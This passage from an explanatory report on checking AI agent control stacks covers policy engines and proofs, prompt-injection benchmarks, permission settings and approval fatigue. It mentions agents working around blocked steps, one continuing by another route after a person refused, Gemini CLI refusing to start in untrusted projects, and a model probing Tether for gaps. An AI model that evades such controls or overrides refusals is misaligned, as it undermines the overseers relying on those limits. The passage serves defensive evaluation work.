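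Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, provide a more recent picture. They reviewed 157 agent projects that had at least 100 GitHub stars in May 2026:

| What the project contained | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Tests related to security or safety | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or similar | 78 | 49.7% |
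| Tests for prompt injection or other deliberate attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

The reviewers recorded whether such tests existed but not whether they worked, so the number of projects with good security tests is probably lower than 95. The last row is the most worrying because most of these projects can run commands or change files, but hardly any test whether hostile text can make the agent misuse that ability.

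Dai and colleagues also found that 152 of the 157 projects gave the agent more than one route to similar powers. For example, an agent might change a file through either an editing tool or a shell command. Of those 152 projects, 142 had some form of approval control. To check that an approval control covers every route, a test suite has to attempt the same forbidden action through each one. Dai and colleagues found few tests that do this.

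Some tests in Gemini CLI, one of the coding agents in the study, check whether the agent avoids destructive shell commands and prefers the file-writing tool to the shell when it creates a file. A pass shows that the model chose well in that situation, but not that the host would have stopped a destructive command. Browser Use, an agent that controls a web browser, has tests of enforcement, which check whether its software blocks prohibited websites and removes password fields from what the model reads. Their results should be the same whatever model the agent uses.

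### Tools for testing one's own rules

A project's test suite can't cover a rule that a customer writes later. Microsoft can test that its engine evaluates "some" and "every" correctly, but only the customer knows which one the rule should use.

Open Policy Agent has a test command for rules written in Rego. The author writes tests in the same language, in rules whose names start with `test_`. This one covers the mixed list:

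```rego
package mail_test

import data.mail

test_mixed_recipients_denied if {
  mail.verdict.decision == "deny" with input as {
    "tool": {"name": "send_email"},
    "policy_target": {"value": {"to": [
      "priya@ourcompany.example",
      "alex@consultant.example"
    ]}}
  }
}
```

`with input as` replaces the real policy input with an invented one, so the test doesn't need an agent or a mail server. The command `opa test ./mail-rules` runs every test in the folder, and adding `--coverage` shows which lines of the policy the tests used. A company can run the command automatically whenever someone edits the rules and reject the edit if a test fails.

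In a Codex CLI rule file, a rule about a shell command can include examples of commands that it should match and others that it shouldn't. Codex checks the examples when it loads the file, so a pattern that is too broad or too narrow causes an error before the agent starts. The examples also help whoever edits the file next. However, they only test each rule's pattern separately, not the verdict when several rules apply to one command.

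The Rego test has a similar gap. It uses handwritten policy input, so it doesn't check whether the ACS manifest would produce that input. If the manifest pointed to the wrong part of the tool call, the test would still pass, but the rule would receive the wrong data in real use. The toolkit's ACS examples include named snapshots with expected verdicts, which a company could copy for its own policies. A snapshot enters at an earlier stage, so the test covers the manifest as well as the rule, but not the host.

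None of these tools can determine which verdicts are correct. If a rule's author wrongly believes that a subsidiary's employees are outsiders, the author will write a rule that denies messages to them and a test that checks for the denial, so the test will pass. It helps if someone else, preferably someone who knows why the company wants the rule, writes down the expected verdicts before seeing the code.

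## What can be proved about a policy or a policy engine?

A mathematical proof can cover every input a control stack might receive, including those that even a large test suite leaves out, such as an email with a mixed list of recipients. Developers have tried to prove both that a policy engine evaluates every policy correctly and that a particular policy permits only what its author intended. A company needs both, because even a correct engine will apply a policy that mistakenly lets the agent email anyone.

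### How Amazon checked Cedar's engine

Cedar, the policy language from Amazon Web Services that ACS accepts as an alternative to Rego, is the best-documented attempt to prove the first claim. A Cedar policy consists of permit and forbid rules. The engine allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. The company with the email agent might write:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
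when { resource.domain == "ourcompany.example" };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when { resource.suspended };
```

Here the resource is the recipient's mailbox, and the second rule stops messages to suspended accounts. If the author misspelled `suspended`, the rule would cause an error. Cedar ignores rules that cause errors, so the ban would silently disappear. Cedar's optional validator prevents this by comparing the rules with a schema that lists each attribute and its type.

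Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe how they checked both the engine and the validator. They began by writing a simplified model of them in Lean, a programming language whose software can check mathematical proofs. The model had 1,673 lines, while the production code, written in Rust, had 15,693. They then proved seven properties of the model:

- If any forbid rule applies, the engine denies the request.
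- If no permit rule applies, the engine denies the request.
- If the engine allows a request, some permit rule applied.
- The order of the rules and any duplicates make no difference.
- The engine can skip rules that are irrelevant to a request without changing the decision.
- A policy that passes the validator never causes a type error, as long as requests follow the schema.
- Every evaluation finishes.

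The proofs took 5,714 lines, most of them about the validator, and Lean checks them all in about three minutes.

But companies run the Rust code, not the model. The team decided against deploying code generated from Lean because few developers know the language and faults would be hard to trace. They also thought the tools for proving things about Rust code directly weren't ready. Instead they used differential random testing, in which a program generates policies, data and requests and gives them to both the model and the Rust code. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong. Each of these tests ran for six hours a day, usually on millions of inputs.

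Some parts of Cedar, such as the policy parser, had no Lean model. The team tested general properties of these parts on random inputs, for example that printing a policy and reading it back produces the same policy.

| Method | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the model and proofs | 4 | The validator never finished on certain inputs |
| Comparing the model with the Rust code | 10 | The Rust code accepted a form of IP address that the model rejected |
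| Testing properties on random inputs | 11 | The parser misread patterns used to match text |

Some of the ten disagreements came from mistakes in the model. In one case, the Rust code handled an IPv6 address correctly and the model didn't. A proof about a model with such a mistake is still valid, but it applies to a slightly different engine from the one the team wanted.

The paper also lists nine bugs that random testing missed. The most worrying was in the Rust code for `in`, the operation that policies use to check whether someone belongs to a group. The generator never produced an input that triggered it. Even a large set of random inputs can lack variety. In a typical run of one generator, 35.5% of the conditions were just "true" or "false". A new generator reduced this to 9.7%, and the team fixed all the listed bugs.

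This is much better evidence than a count of unit tests, and it should make a company fairly confident that Cedar applies rules as documented. But it doesn't show that the rules themselves are sound, because all seven properties hold even for a policy that permits everyone to do everything.

### Searching all possible requests

To check a particular policy, a developer can use an SMT solver, the kind of program Progent uses to compare old and new permissions. The solver treats the parts of a request as unknowns and looks for values that make a formula true. The formula for an unwanted permission is:

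$$\exists r:\ \text{allowed}(r) \land \text{unwanted}(r)$$

The formula is true if the policy allows some request *r* that the author wants to prevent. If the solver finds such a request, it returns it as a counterexample. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such request exists among those the formula can describe, however many there are.

The policy has to be in a form that the solver can use, and many policy languages are too flexible for this. Amazon designed Cedar to be analyzable, and Disselkoen and colleagues describe its translation into logic as sound, complete and decidable. This means that an "unsatisfiable" answer can be trusted, any counterexample is real, and a solver can in principle always reach an answer.

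A solver can also check that two versions of a policy allow exactly the same requests. *Cedar* (2024), which introduced the language, gives the example of a developer who reorganises policies and wants to confirm that nobody's permissions have changed. The same search would have caught the faulty email rule that used "some" where the author meant "every", by returning a counterexample such as a message to both Priya and the consultant.

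Google's *Securing the agentic era* (August 2026) announced a similar checker for CEL, a small language for writing conditions. In Google's example, a policy controls which software may run in production. The developer uses the solver to check that the policy refuses every request that has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator. The solver finds a privileged production request without approval that the policy accepts. This points the developer to the faulty condition, which admits privileged software without checking for approval. Google suggests running such checks automatically on policy changes written by AI.

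### Could the agent merge a pull request?

The GitHub policy from OpenShell's documentation is small enough to check by hand. It runs in `enforce` mode and combines the `read-write` preset with three deny rules:

| What the rule is meant to block | Path | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a review | `/repos/*/pulls/*/reviews` | POST |
| Altering branch protection | `/repos/*/branches/*/protection` | PUT |
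| Any use of rulesets | `/repos/*/rulesets` | Any |

Rulesets are another way to restrict changes to important branches. According to NVIDIA, the `read-write` preset permits requests with the methods GET, HEAD, OPTIONS, POST, PUT and PATCH. With *m* for the method and *p* for the path, the policy becomes:

$$\text{allowed}(m,p) = m \in \{\text{GET, HEAD, OPTIONS, POST, PUT, PATCH}\} \land \neg\,\text{denied}(m,p)$$

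A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it makes the change part of the project. GitHub merges a pull request when it receives a PUT request at a path such as this one:

`/repos/ourcompany/website/pulls/42/merge`

The preset includes PUT. The path ends in `merge`, so it doesn't match the rules for paths that end in `reviews`, `protection` or `rulesets`. The policy therefore allows the request, and a solver checking whether the agent could merge a pull request would return a similar request.

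The author may have wanted this. The three bans keep the agent from approving its own work and from removing the settings that require approval. If those settings require a person's review, GitHub should refuse to merge an unreviewed change even though OpenShell allows the request. The agent could merge its own code without review if the project has no such settings. The solver can't determine which case the author had in mind. An author who wants to prohibit merging could add a fourth deny rule for PUT requests to `/repos/*/*/pulls/*/merge` and repeat the search.

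The example also shows why the solver has to interpret a policy exactly as the engine does. GitHub's paths include both an owner and a project, here `ourcompany` and `website`, but the deny rules have only one star in that position. In many pattern languages, a single star matches one part of a path. If OpenShell works that way, none of the three rules would match the GitHub paths they seem to be written for. The schema reference lists `*` and `**` as separate wildcards but doesn't explain how they differ for paths. Merging is possible under either interpretation, but anyone who copies the example should test that the deny rules work.

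### OpenShell's policy prover

OpenShell has its own tool for questions like these. *feat(prover): add native Rust policy prover with Z3 solver* (zredlined, 2026) describes a version added to the project on 9 April. It used the Z3 solver to check whether a sandbox's policy let data leave the sandbox, and whether it let the agent write to a service that it was only supposed to read. Among other things, it looked for permitted connections whose contents the proxy doesn't inspect.

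By October 2026, NVIDIA described a more general check against a boundary set by the operator. The prover's inputs are the policy, the boundary and any access that comes from connected services. It translates details such as the program, server, method and path into conditions for Z3, which then searches for an action that the policy permits and the boundary doesn't:

$$\exists a:\ \text{policy}(a) \land \neg\,\text{boundary}(a)$$

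If there is no such action, the policy stays within the boundary. Otherwise, the prover reports a specific action that exceeds it.

This is most useful when agents can ask for more access. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* explains how that worked in May 2026, when the feature was off by default. After OpenShell blocks a request, the agent can propose a new network rule for a developer to approve or reject. In one example, the agent asks to update documentation:

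```yaml
method: PUT
path: "/repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/contents/docs/**"
```

Suppose the operator's boundary allows changes only inside `docs`, and the agent proposes the same rule without the folder restriction. The prover could report a counterexample, such as a change to a program file that the proposed rule would allow, so the reviewer wouldn't have to spot the missing restriction. The agent also submits a reason for each proposal, but NVIDIA treats the reason as background and the rule as what is being approved. This is wise because a manipulated agent could give a convincing reason for a dangerous rule.

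NVIDIA presents the prover's results as evidence for human and AI reviewers. The project's developers have also proposed letting OpenShell approve a change automatically, but only if the prover finds no new access of the kinds it tracks and the sandbox's operator has turned on automatic approval.

The prover covers only the permissions that its developers have modelled. An early prototype of the boundary check couldn't handle deny rules, query parameters, GraphQL or MCP rules, and returned "unsupported" for any of them. That is a safe response, but the prototype could not have reached a verdict on the GitHub example, which has three deny rules. It is unclear which of these gaps remain.

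The prover and the proxy also use different software to interpret a policy. NVIDIA's documentation from June shows the proxy using an Open Policy Agent engine, while the prover uses its own translation of the policy for Z3. If the two interpret `*` differently, a correct proof might not hold for the policy the proxy enforces. Cedar's developers test for such differences with random inputs, but there is no known published comparison of OpenShell's prover and proxy.

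### Tether: proofs about sequences of actions

The solver checks above cover one request at a time, so they can't detect a leak that takes several steps. AgentCap's analyser goes a little further and lists which permissions an agent could hold together. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, November 2026) proves properties of whole sequences of actions. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind or elsewhere in Google.

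Their main example involves a confidential list of servers and a harmless report. An agent uploads the report to GitHub, copies the server list over the report, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but only the second leaks the server list.

Tether runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, records its system calls and holds its outgoing web requests at a proxy. It translates these records into a series of abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload. Every file has a label, and copying a file passes its label on. For example, if a command copies a server list labelled "sensitive" into a report and then tries to upload the report, a rule that allows uploads only of public files blocks the upload. If the policy allows every action, Tether keeps the command's changes and forwards its requests. Otherwise it discards both.

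#### What the team proved

The engine and its policies are both written in Lean, and the prototype runs the Lean definitions directly, so there is no separate production version that could differ from the model. Sistla and colleagues proved four properties that hold for any policy:

- Adding a rule that allows an action can't override an existing rule that denies it.
- No other rule can bypass a policy marked as required.
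- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- A denied action doesn't change any labels or privileges.

The paper also proves seven properties of the 24-rule policy used in its experiments. One is that data labelled "secret" never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start. Another is that the agent can't gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data. The properties hold for sequences of any length. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean checks every step. A person still has to check that the statements being proved are the right ones.

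The proofs take the abstract actions as given. Isolate, the software that works out those actions from system calls, has not been proved correct. The team fuzzed it by producing the same data flow in many different ways and checking that Tether reached the expected decision. They also had another model try to bypass Tether. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the team fixed gaps in the tracing. No proof about abstract actions could have revealed those gaps, because the missing actions never reached the policy engine. The test used only ten tasks in a simple artificial environment, so other gaps may remain.

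#### What it costs

In recorded runs from two coding benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that the team counted as within its scope. It also stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). In 50 of those, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to. In another 17, a command, such as a search for a word in every folder, opened confidential files whose contents the agent may not have used.

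Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model to review commands, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given Tether's policy, it stopped 3.5% of harmless runs, fewer than Tether did, but caught slightly fewer attacks.

Tether's figures probably overstate how well it would work in practice. The team refined its policy on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too much harmless work, so false alarms are likely to be more common on new tasks. The 344 attacks also exclude any that used background processes or databases, which Tether can block outright but can't track in detail. The team estimates that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other would require judging content, such as whether new code in a permitted file is malicious, which rules about data flow can't do.

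The tracing tool also slowed the experiments noticeably, though the paper gives no figure. Someone also has to label the sensitive files and adjust the lists of permitted paths and servers for each task.

### Typed tools and general shells

The email agent's `send_email` tool is typed, meaning each argument has a name and a known purpose, so a rule can look up the recipient directly. But a shell command is just text, and two commands that look different can have the same effect.

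Sistla and colleagues illustrate the difference between typed tools and a general shell with Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that Amazon released in August 2026 for rules about past actions. With a typed `CopyFile` tool, a Dogwood rule can forbid the agent from uploading any file it copied from the server list in the past 24 hours, because every recorded copy includes its source and destination. With a general shell, the record contains only the command's text. The rule then has to match one exact command, which misses the same copy written another way, or use a wildcard for the whole text.

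Amazon's Strands Box, from October, narrows the gap with its own shell, which records the files that its built-in commands read and write. Some other programs run without these records.

Even with typed tools, a rule based on past events struggles when data passes through several files. Dogwood has no labels to pass along, so its author has to describe each possible chain. If there are *m* actions that can copy data and the author wants to cover chains of up to *k* steps, the number of patterns is:

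$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} m^j$$

With three such actions, covering sequences of up to four steps takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and none of them would match a five-step sequence. The policy author could instead ban the upload of any file written after the agent read the server list, but this would also block harmless reports. Tether needs only one rule because the label follows the data.

The team that built Tether made this comparison, using an example that suits labels well. Whichever product is better, a policy is much easier to write and check for an agent that can do its job with a few typed tools, like the email assistant, than for an agent with a shell.

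### What the proofs assume

Like the guarantees of ACS, all these proofs cover only actions that reach the engine. Tether therefore has to block some Linux features that move data without the system calls it records. In the experiments, it could decrypt web traffic only for simulated servers, so wider use would require an additional proxy. Its guarantees also depend on the Linux kernel, the tracing software and Lean working correctly.

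The engine's inputs must also be correct, and for Tether they include the labels on files. Tether's benchmark policy treats a file that matches no labelling rule as public and trusted. If an administrator forgets to label a new customer database, the agent can upload it without violating the theorem about secret data or any other proved property, because the database was never labelled secret.

Finally, the property proved has to be the one that matters. Suppose a policy writer wants to keep unreviewed code out of a GitHub project. They add the fourth deny rule, and the solver confirms that the agent can't send the request that merges a pull request. However, NVIDIA's documentation example uses a PUT request to change a file directly, without a pull request, and the `read-write` preset also permits PUT. Unless GitHub's own settings prevent it, the agent could still change the code this way,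 even though the proof about merging is correct.

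## What do attack benchmarks and real use show?

Unit tests and proofs leave out the model that proposes actions, the attacker who tries to manipulate it and the employee who clicks "approve". Attack benchmarks add the model and a simulated attacker. There is much less evidence about the employee, and it comes from small studies and incident reports.

### How a prompt-injection benchmark works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four settings for an agent: an office with email and calendars, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. The attacker's instruction is in something the agent reads while it works, such as a message or a web page.

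The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. For example, the bank's 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks make 144 of the 629 pairs. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and inboxes to see what the agent did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

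They report three rates:

- **Clean completion:** the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Completion under attack:** the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.
- **Attack success rate:** the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met.

In 2024, every model tested on AgentDojo completed less than 66% of the tasks without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in just under a quarter of cases. Current models complete many more of the tasks and resist many more of the attacks, so AgentDojo is now an easy test.

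### Why attack success alone is misleading

Suppose a small benchmark has 10 user tasks and 5 injection tasks, which makes 50 pairs. These invented results show why a buyer needs all three rates:

| Control stack | Clean tasks completed | Completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 10 | 26 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Refuses every tool call | 0 of 10 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
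| Discards any document that looks suspicious | 8 of 10 | 12 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Checks the recipient of each payment | 7 of 10 | 33 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

The stack that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, but it completes no tasks. The last two stacks look almost the same unless the table includes task completion under attack. One of them discards suspicious documents, so an attacker who can't steal money can still stop the company from paying a bill by adding a suspicious sentence to it.

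### Harder tasks and attackers who adapt

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo makes defences that fix a plan at the start look better than they are, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. All 60 AgentDyn tasks require this, and they take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. They also include legitimate instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in, so a defence can't do well by ignoring every instruction in outside text.

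They tested ten defences. These are some of the results with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

| Defence | Clean tasks completed | Completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard 2, a filter for suspicious text | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT, which plans limits and revises them | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
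| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL scored the same as the invented stack that refuses everything, with all four models in the main comparison. Progent completed 4 of the 60 clean tasks with GPT-4o and 15 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute this to the number of tools, because the model that writes Progent's policy gets more permissions wrong when it has more tools to choose from, and the errors build up over a long task.

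The test was somewhat unfair to stacks that rely on human approval. Agents kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, so the researchers told them to finish every task without asking. There were also only 60 tasks, so each one moves the completion rate by 1.7 points. Still, the result is in the same direction as other teams' results for Progent.

Fixed attacks, like those in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, understate what an attacker can achieve by adapting to the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of attack and found that, with GPT-4o-mini, five defences stopped almost all the fixed attacks, but only Progent remained effective against adaptive ones. The success rate against PIGuard, a classifier that looks for injected instructions, rose from zero with fixed attacks to 28.0% with adaptive ones. Progent limits what an agent can do and doesn't have to recognise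 hostile text, so its result is good evidence for that approach. But agents using Progent completed very few of AgentDyn's tasks, so a company would have to find a policy that keeps the security and lets agents complete more of their work.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed much more often when the user names no action and tells the agent to do whatever a document says. A request to "deal with Alice's email" gives a person or model very little information for writing a policy.

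### When the model ignores the attack

An attack can fail because the policy blocked it or because the model never tried it. For an attack that takes one tool call, the rate is a product:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{calls proposed}}{\text{attacks}} \times \frac{\text{calls allowed}}{\text{calls proposed}}$$

The attack success rate depends on how often the model proposes the attacker's call and how often the policy allows that call, but only the second factor describes the control stack. If the model proposes the call in 2 of 100 attacks and the policy allows both, the rate is 2% even though the policy stopped nothing. If the model proposes it in 40 of 100 attacks and the policy stops 38, the rate is also 2%.

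This problem grows as models get better at resisting attacks. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026), Claude Code ran 288 times under attack, using the model Opus 5.5. It completed every task and never proposed an unauthorised action, so the runtime check under study had nothing to deny. A vendor could advertise this result as a 0% attack success rate, but the paper acknowledges that the runs don't measure the check's effectiveness.

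*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tried to separate the effect of enforcement from the agents' own behavior in four coding agents. A gate that blocked destructive operations denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. With no gate and only neutral instructions, the agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. The author attributes the absence of violations under the gate to the gate itself, and the low number of attempts to the agents. The study's preset analysis was inconclusive, which is unsurprising with so few attempts.

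A benchmark's tasks may also have little in common with the user's. AgentDojo's banking tasks include payments to outsiders, which the company's email rule doesn't cover. AgentDojo scores depend on policies written for the benchmark's own tasks. A good result means the stack can enforce a suitable policy, but the company still has to write its own.

### Tests that isolate the permission check

The most direct way to measure the policy is to keep the model and the attackers the same and change only the permissions. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, did roughly this with Open Agent Passport, an open specification for checking tool calls before they run. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software. It runs a public contest in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. The levels of the contest use the same model but different policies:

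| | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy allows | Any recipient, high limits | No capabilities, $0 limit |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful attacks | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

Under the permissive policy, the model on its own stopped 202 attempts, about a quarter of the total, by not proposing a transfer, so these never reached the policy engine. The engine allowed 581 of the other 586. The remaining seven successes date from before the engine was fully connected.

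The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the restrictive policy allowed nothing. It is evidence that the attackers found no way around the check, even for a $5,000 prize, but not that a policy permitting some payments would be safe, and mistakes in the rules would matter there. The contest results also don't count legitimate transfers, so we can't calculate a completion rate. And the contestants chose their own level and hadn't seen the policy. A test with a policy that allows payments to real suppliers and refuses all others would be far more informative.

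Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, come closer to this. They took six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and ran them all with the same model, GLM-5.2. They then switched each product's own security settings on and off, one at a time, in 2,500 trials. Each trial has a list of checks for the user's task and another for the attacker's goals, and the rates count checks, not whole tasks:

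| Setting switched on | Attacker's checks met | User's checks met |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | Down 24.5 points |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | Down 34.0 points |
| Project marked as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80% |
| List of permitted commands | Down 48.1 points | Down 1.5 points |
| Limits on file paths | Down 48.1 points | Up 0.3 points |
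| List of forbidden commands | Down 40.4 points | Up 5.2 points |
| Permissions for MCP tools | Down 28.1 points | Up 0.5 points |

The rows use different tasks and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the settings. But they show that permission settings can stop many attacks with little harm to the agents' work. The list of forbidden commands improved that work, mainly because it stopped some attacks that would have put secret keys into the reports users asked for.

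The two large losses came almost entirely from tasks that needed what the setting blocked. Of the 162 checks that agents no longer met under network isolation, 161 needed the network. Nearly all the losses in read-only mode came from tasks that required the agent to change something. A company that matched the setting to the task would avoid most of these losses. The loss for untrusted projects came entirely from Gemini CLI, which refused to start in them.

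In the first row's test, a second language model answered the permission requests when automatic approval was off. The 29.2% therefore reflects that model's judgement, and a tired employee might do better or worse.

### How often limits block legitimate work

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much enforced limits hinder coding agents when nobody is attacking. The team, from the company Accomplish AI, ran 12 combinations of model and coding agent on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The agents first ran as administrators with no restrictions. Under the strictest policy, they ran as ordinary users, could write to only a few folders, and could reach only 205 approved internet domains and the agent vendor's own servers.

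Every combination completed fewer tasks under the strict policy, with losses of 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of that loss appeared as soon as the agents lost administrator rights, before the team added any limits on files or the network.

About a third of the trials with complete records hit at least one block. The agents rarely gave up and instead looked for another way to do the job, often by building a blocked tool from source code. They then ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. The average cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success and the largest increase in cost.

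The losses were also predictable. Before testing any agents, the team ran each task's published solution under the policy. The agents' success rate barely changed on the 50 tasks whose solution still worked (73.8% to 71.8%), but it fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 that needed a different solution.

These figures may overstate how much restrictions hinder agents in a stack that explains its refusals, because the agents tested didn't know about the policy and saw only error messages from the operating system. Davidovich and colleagues also say they measured how much the restrictions hindered the agents, not how secure the restrictions were.

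Rules on individual actions can interfere much less with legitimate tasks. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs in which the user approves one specific action. All 97 of AgentDojo's clean tasks went through without a false block, with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task. But simulated approvers answered the prompts, and AgentDojo's tasks are short.

All of this evidence comes from benchmarks. No independent study seems to have measured how often a deployed control stack blocks legitimate work in an ordinary company.

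### What people do with permission requests

Permission prompts are only useful if people read them. In a study of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read the prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" to make them go away. The sample is tiny, but larger collections of evidence point the same way.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action, such as when it showed the command that starts a script but not what the script would do. Some reports had both problems. Since people file reports when something goes wrong, these numbers don't measure how often automatic approval leads to trouble.

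People who frequently approve an agent's actions may still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than newcomers but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from checking each step to watching the whole job. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. In that case, a control stack that learned its rules from past approvals would be learning from decisions made by tired or rushed users.

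One practitioner in that study refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. A rule on the outcome, such as which server may receive data, would have covered both approaches.

Vendors have responded by asking users for approval less often. Anthropic reports that Claude Code shows 84% fewer prompts when it approves sandboxed commands automatically. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites this figure but warns that the approach works only if the sandbox is configured correctly. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, Anthropic introduced Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands, partly to reduce approval fatigue.

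Better options in permission prompts also seem to help. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system in which "Always Allow" covers only a limited area, such as one folder, instead of everything the tool can do. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as with ordinary prompts.

There seems to be no independent figure for the share of permission requests that people approve in everyday work. That is probably the most important missing number for a company deciding whether to send doubtful emails to a manager for approval.

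### How broad real configurations are

Most published agent configurations declare no permission limits. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports declared permission boundaries in only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files found in public code repositories. By comparison, 33% of the workflow files for GitHub Actions, an older automation service, declared permissions. The paper describes its detection method as fragile. Developers can also keep rules in personal settings that they never publish, so the true share of agents with limits is surely higher than 0.5%, though how much higher is unclear.

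The same study found that in 58% of cases, nobody had changed these files since adding them. A permission that made sense for the first task may well still be there a year later.

When people do write rules, the rules can be very broad. The configuration published with *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) allows Claude Code to run every shell command and to read, write and edit files without asking. It blocks the web tools, three download programs and access to several files that hold keys and passwords, and it turns on the sandbox. This is a reasonable design for research software that has to run unfamiliar scripts, but it relies almost entirely on the sandbox, since banning three programs doesn't stop others from using the network.

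Working out by hand which permissions an agent needs is tedious. *Aletheia* (2026) proposes to automate this for the rules in a code repository. A language model translates the rules into separate permissions that a sandbox can enforce, so that a test can remove them one at a time to find which ones the task doesn't need.

### Audits, fixes and incidents

Another part of Zhu and colleagues' work comes closest to an independent audit of named products. They looked for ten kinds of security control in 40 coding agents, using documentation and, where available, source code. They confirmed that the control existed in 205 of the 400 combinations, but users had to turn it on themselves in 109 of those. In 53% of cases for closed-source products, compared with 16% for open-source ones, they couldn't determine whether the control existed. This is a practical argument for open source, since outsiders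 can check which controls a product has.

The separate control stacks have had less outside scrutiny. Gooding reported in April 2026 that no third party had audited Microsoft's toolkit. None of the benchmarks above tested ACS, OpenShell or Galileo's Agent Control, so their results don't apply to those products.

Vendors have published fixes for bugs that kept permission rules from applying, such as the network bug in Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime and the authorization bypasses in Microsoft's toolkit. The fixes are mildly reassuring because they show that people were checking for these bugs, but they also mean that some users had correct rules that weren't being enforced.

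Configuration mistakes can have the same effect. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that misconfigured test environments had let its models reach real organisations. Zhu and colleagues cite network isolation failures during cybersecurity evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI. If specialists at these companies can wrongly believe that an agent is cut off from the internet, so can people at ordinary companies. Before each run, Davidovich and colleagues used software to try to break every restriction, and they discarded any run in which a restriction was inactive.

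## How can a user check that a stack works as intended?

A company can check its control stack by attempting something the stack forbids and checking outside the stack whether it happened. For the email agent, that means trying to send a forbidden message and seeing whether it arrives. Most of the effort is preparation, because the company first has to know exactly what it wants to forbid, which software it has installed and which policy that software has loaded.

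### Limits and routes

The company should first write its limits in plain language. For the email agent, they might be:

- The agent may send ordinary text to company addresses without asking.
- It must get a manager's approval before it sends customer data to company addresses.
- It must never send salary data to anyone.
- It must never send anything to an outside address, even if the message also goes to colleagues.
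- If the stack can't tell who will receive a message or what it contains, the message must not go out.

The next job is to list every route by which the agent could break these limits:

| Route | How to find it | Choice for the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that deliver something to a person | Get the tool list from each MCP server and from the host's own code | Check every call |
| Shell commands | Look for any tool that runs commands or code | Remove it |
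| Direct network connections | Read the sandbox's network rules | Allow only the mail gateway |
| Credentials | Search the agent's files and environment variables, and list the mail account's active tokens | Keep them in the gateway |
| Other agents and scheduled jobs | List everything that acts on the agent's messages or files | Remove them or apply the same limits |

If the tool lists contain `send_email`, `reply_email`, `forward_email`, `invite_to_meeting` and `share_file`, a rule for `send_email` alone would leave an agent four other ways to send text to an outsider.

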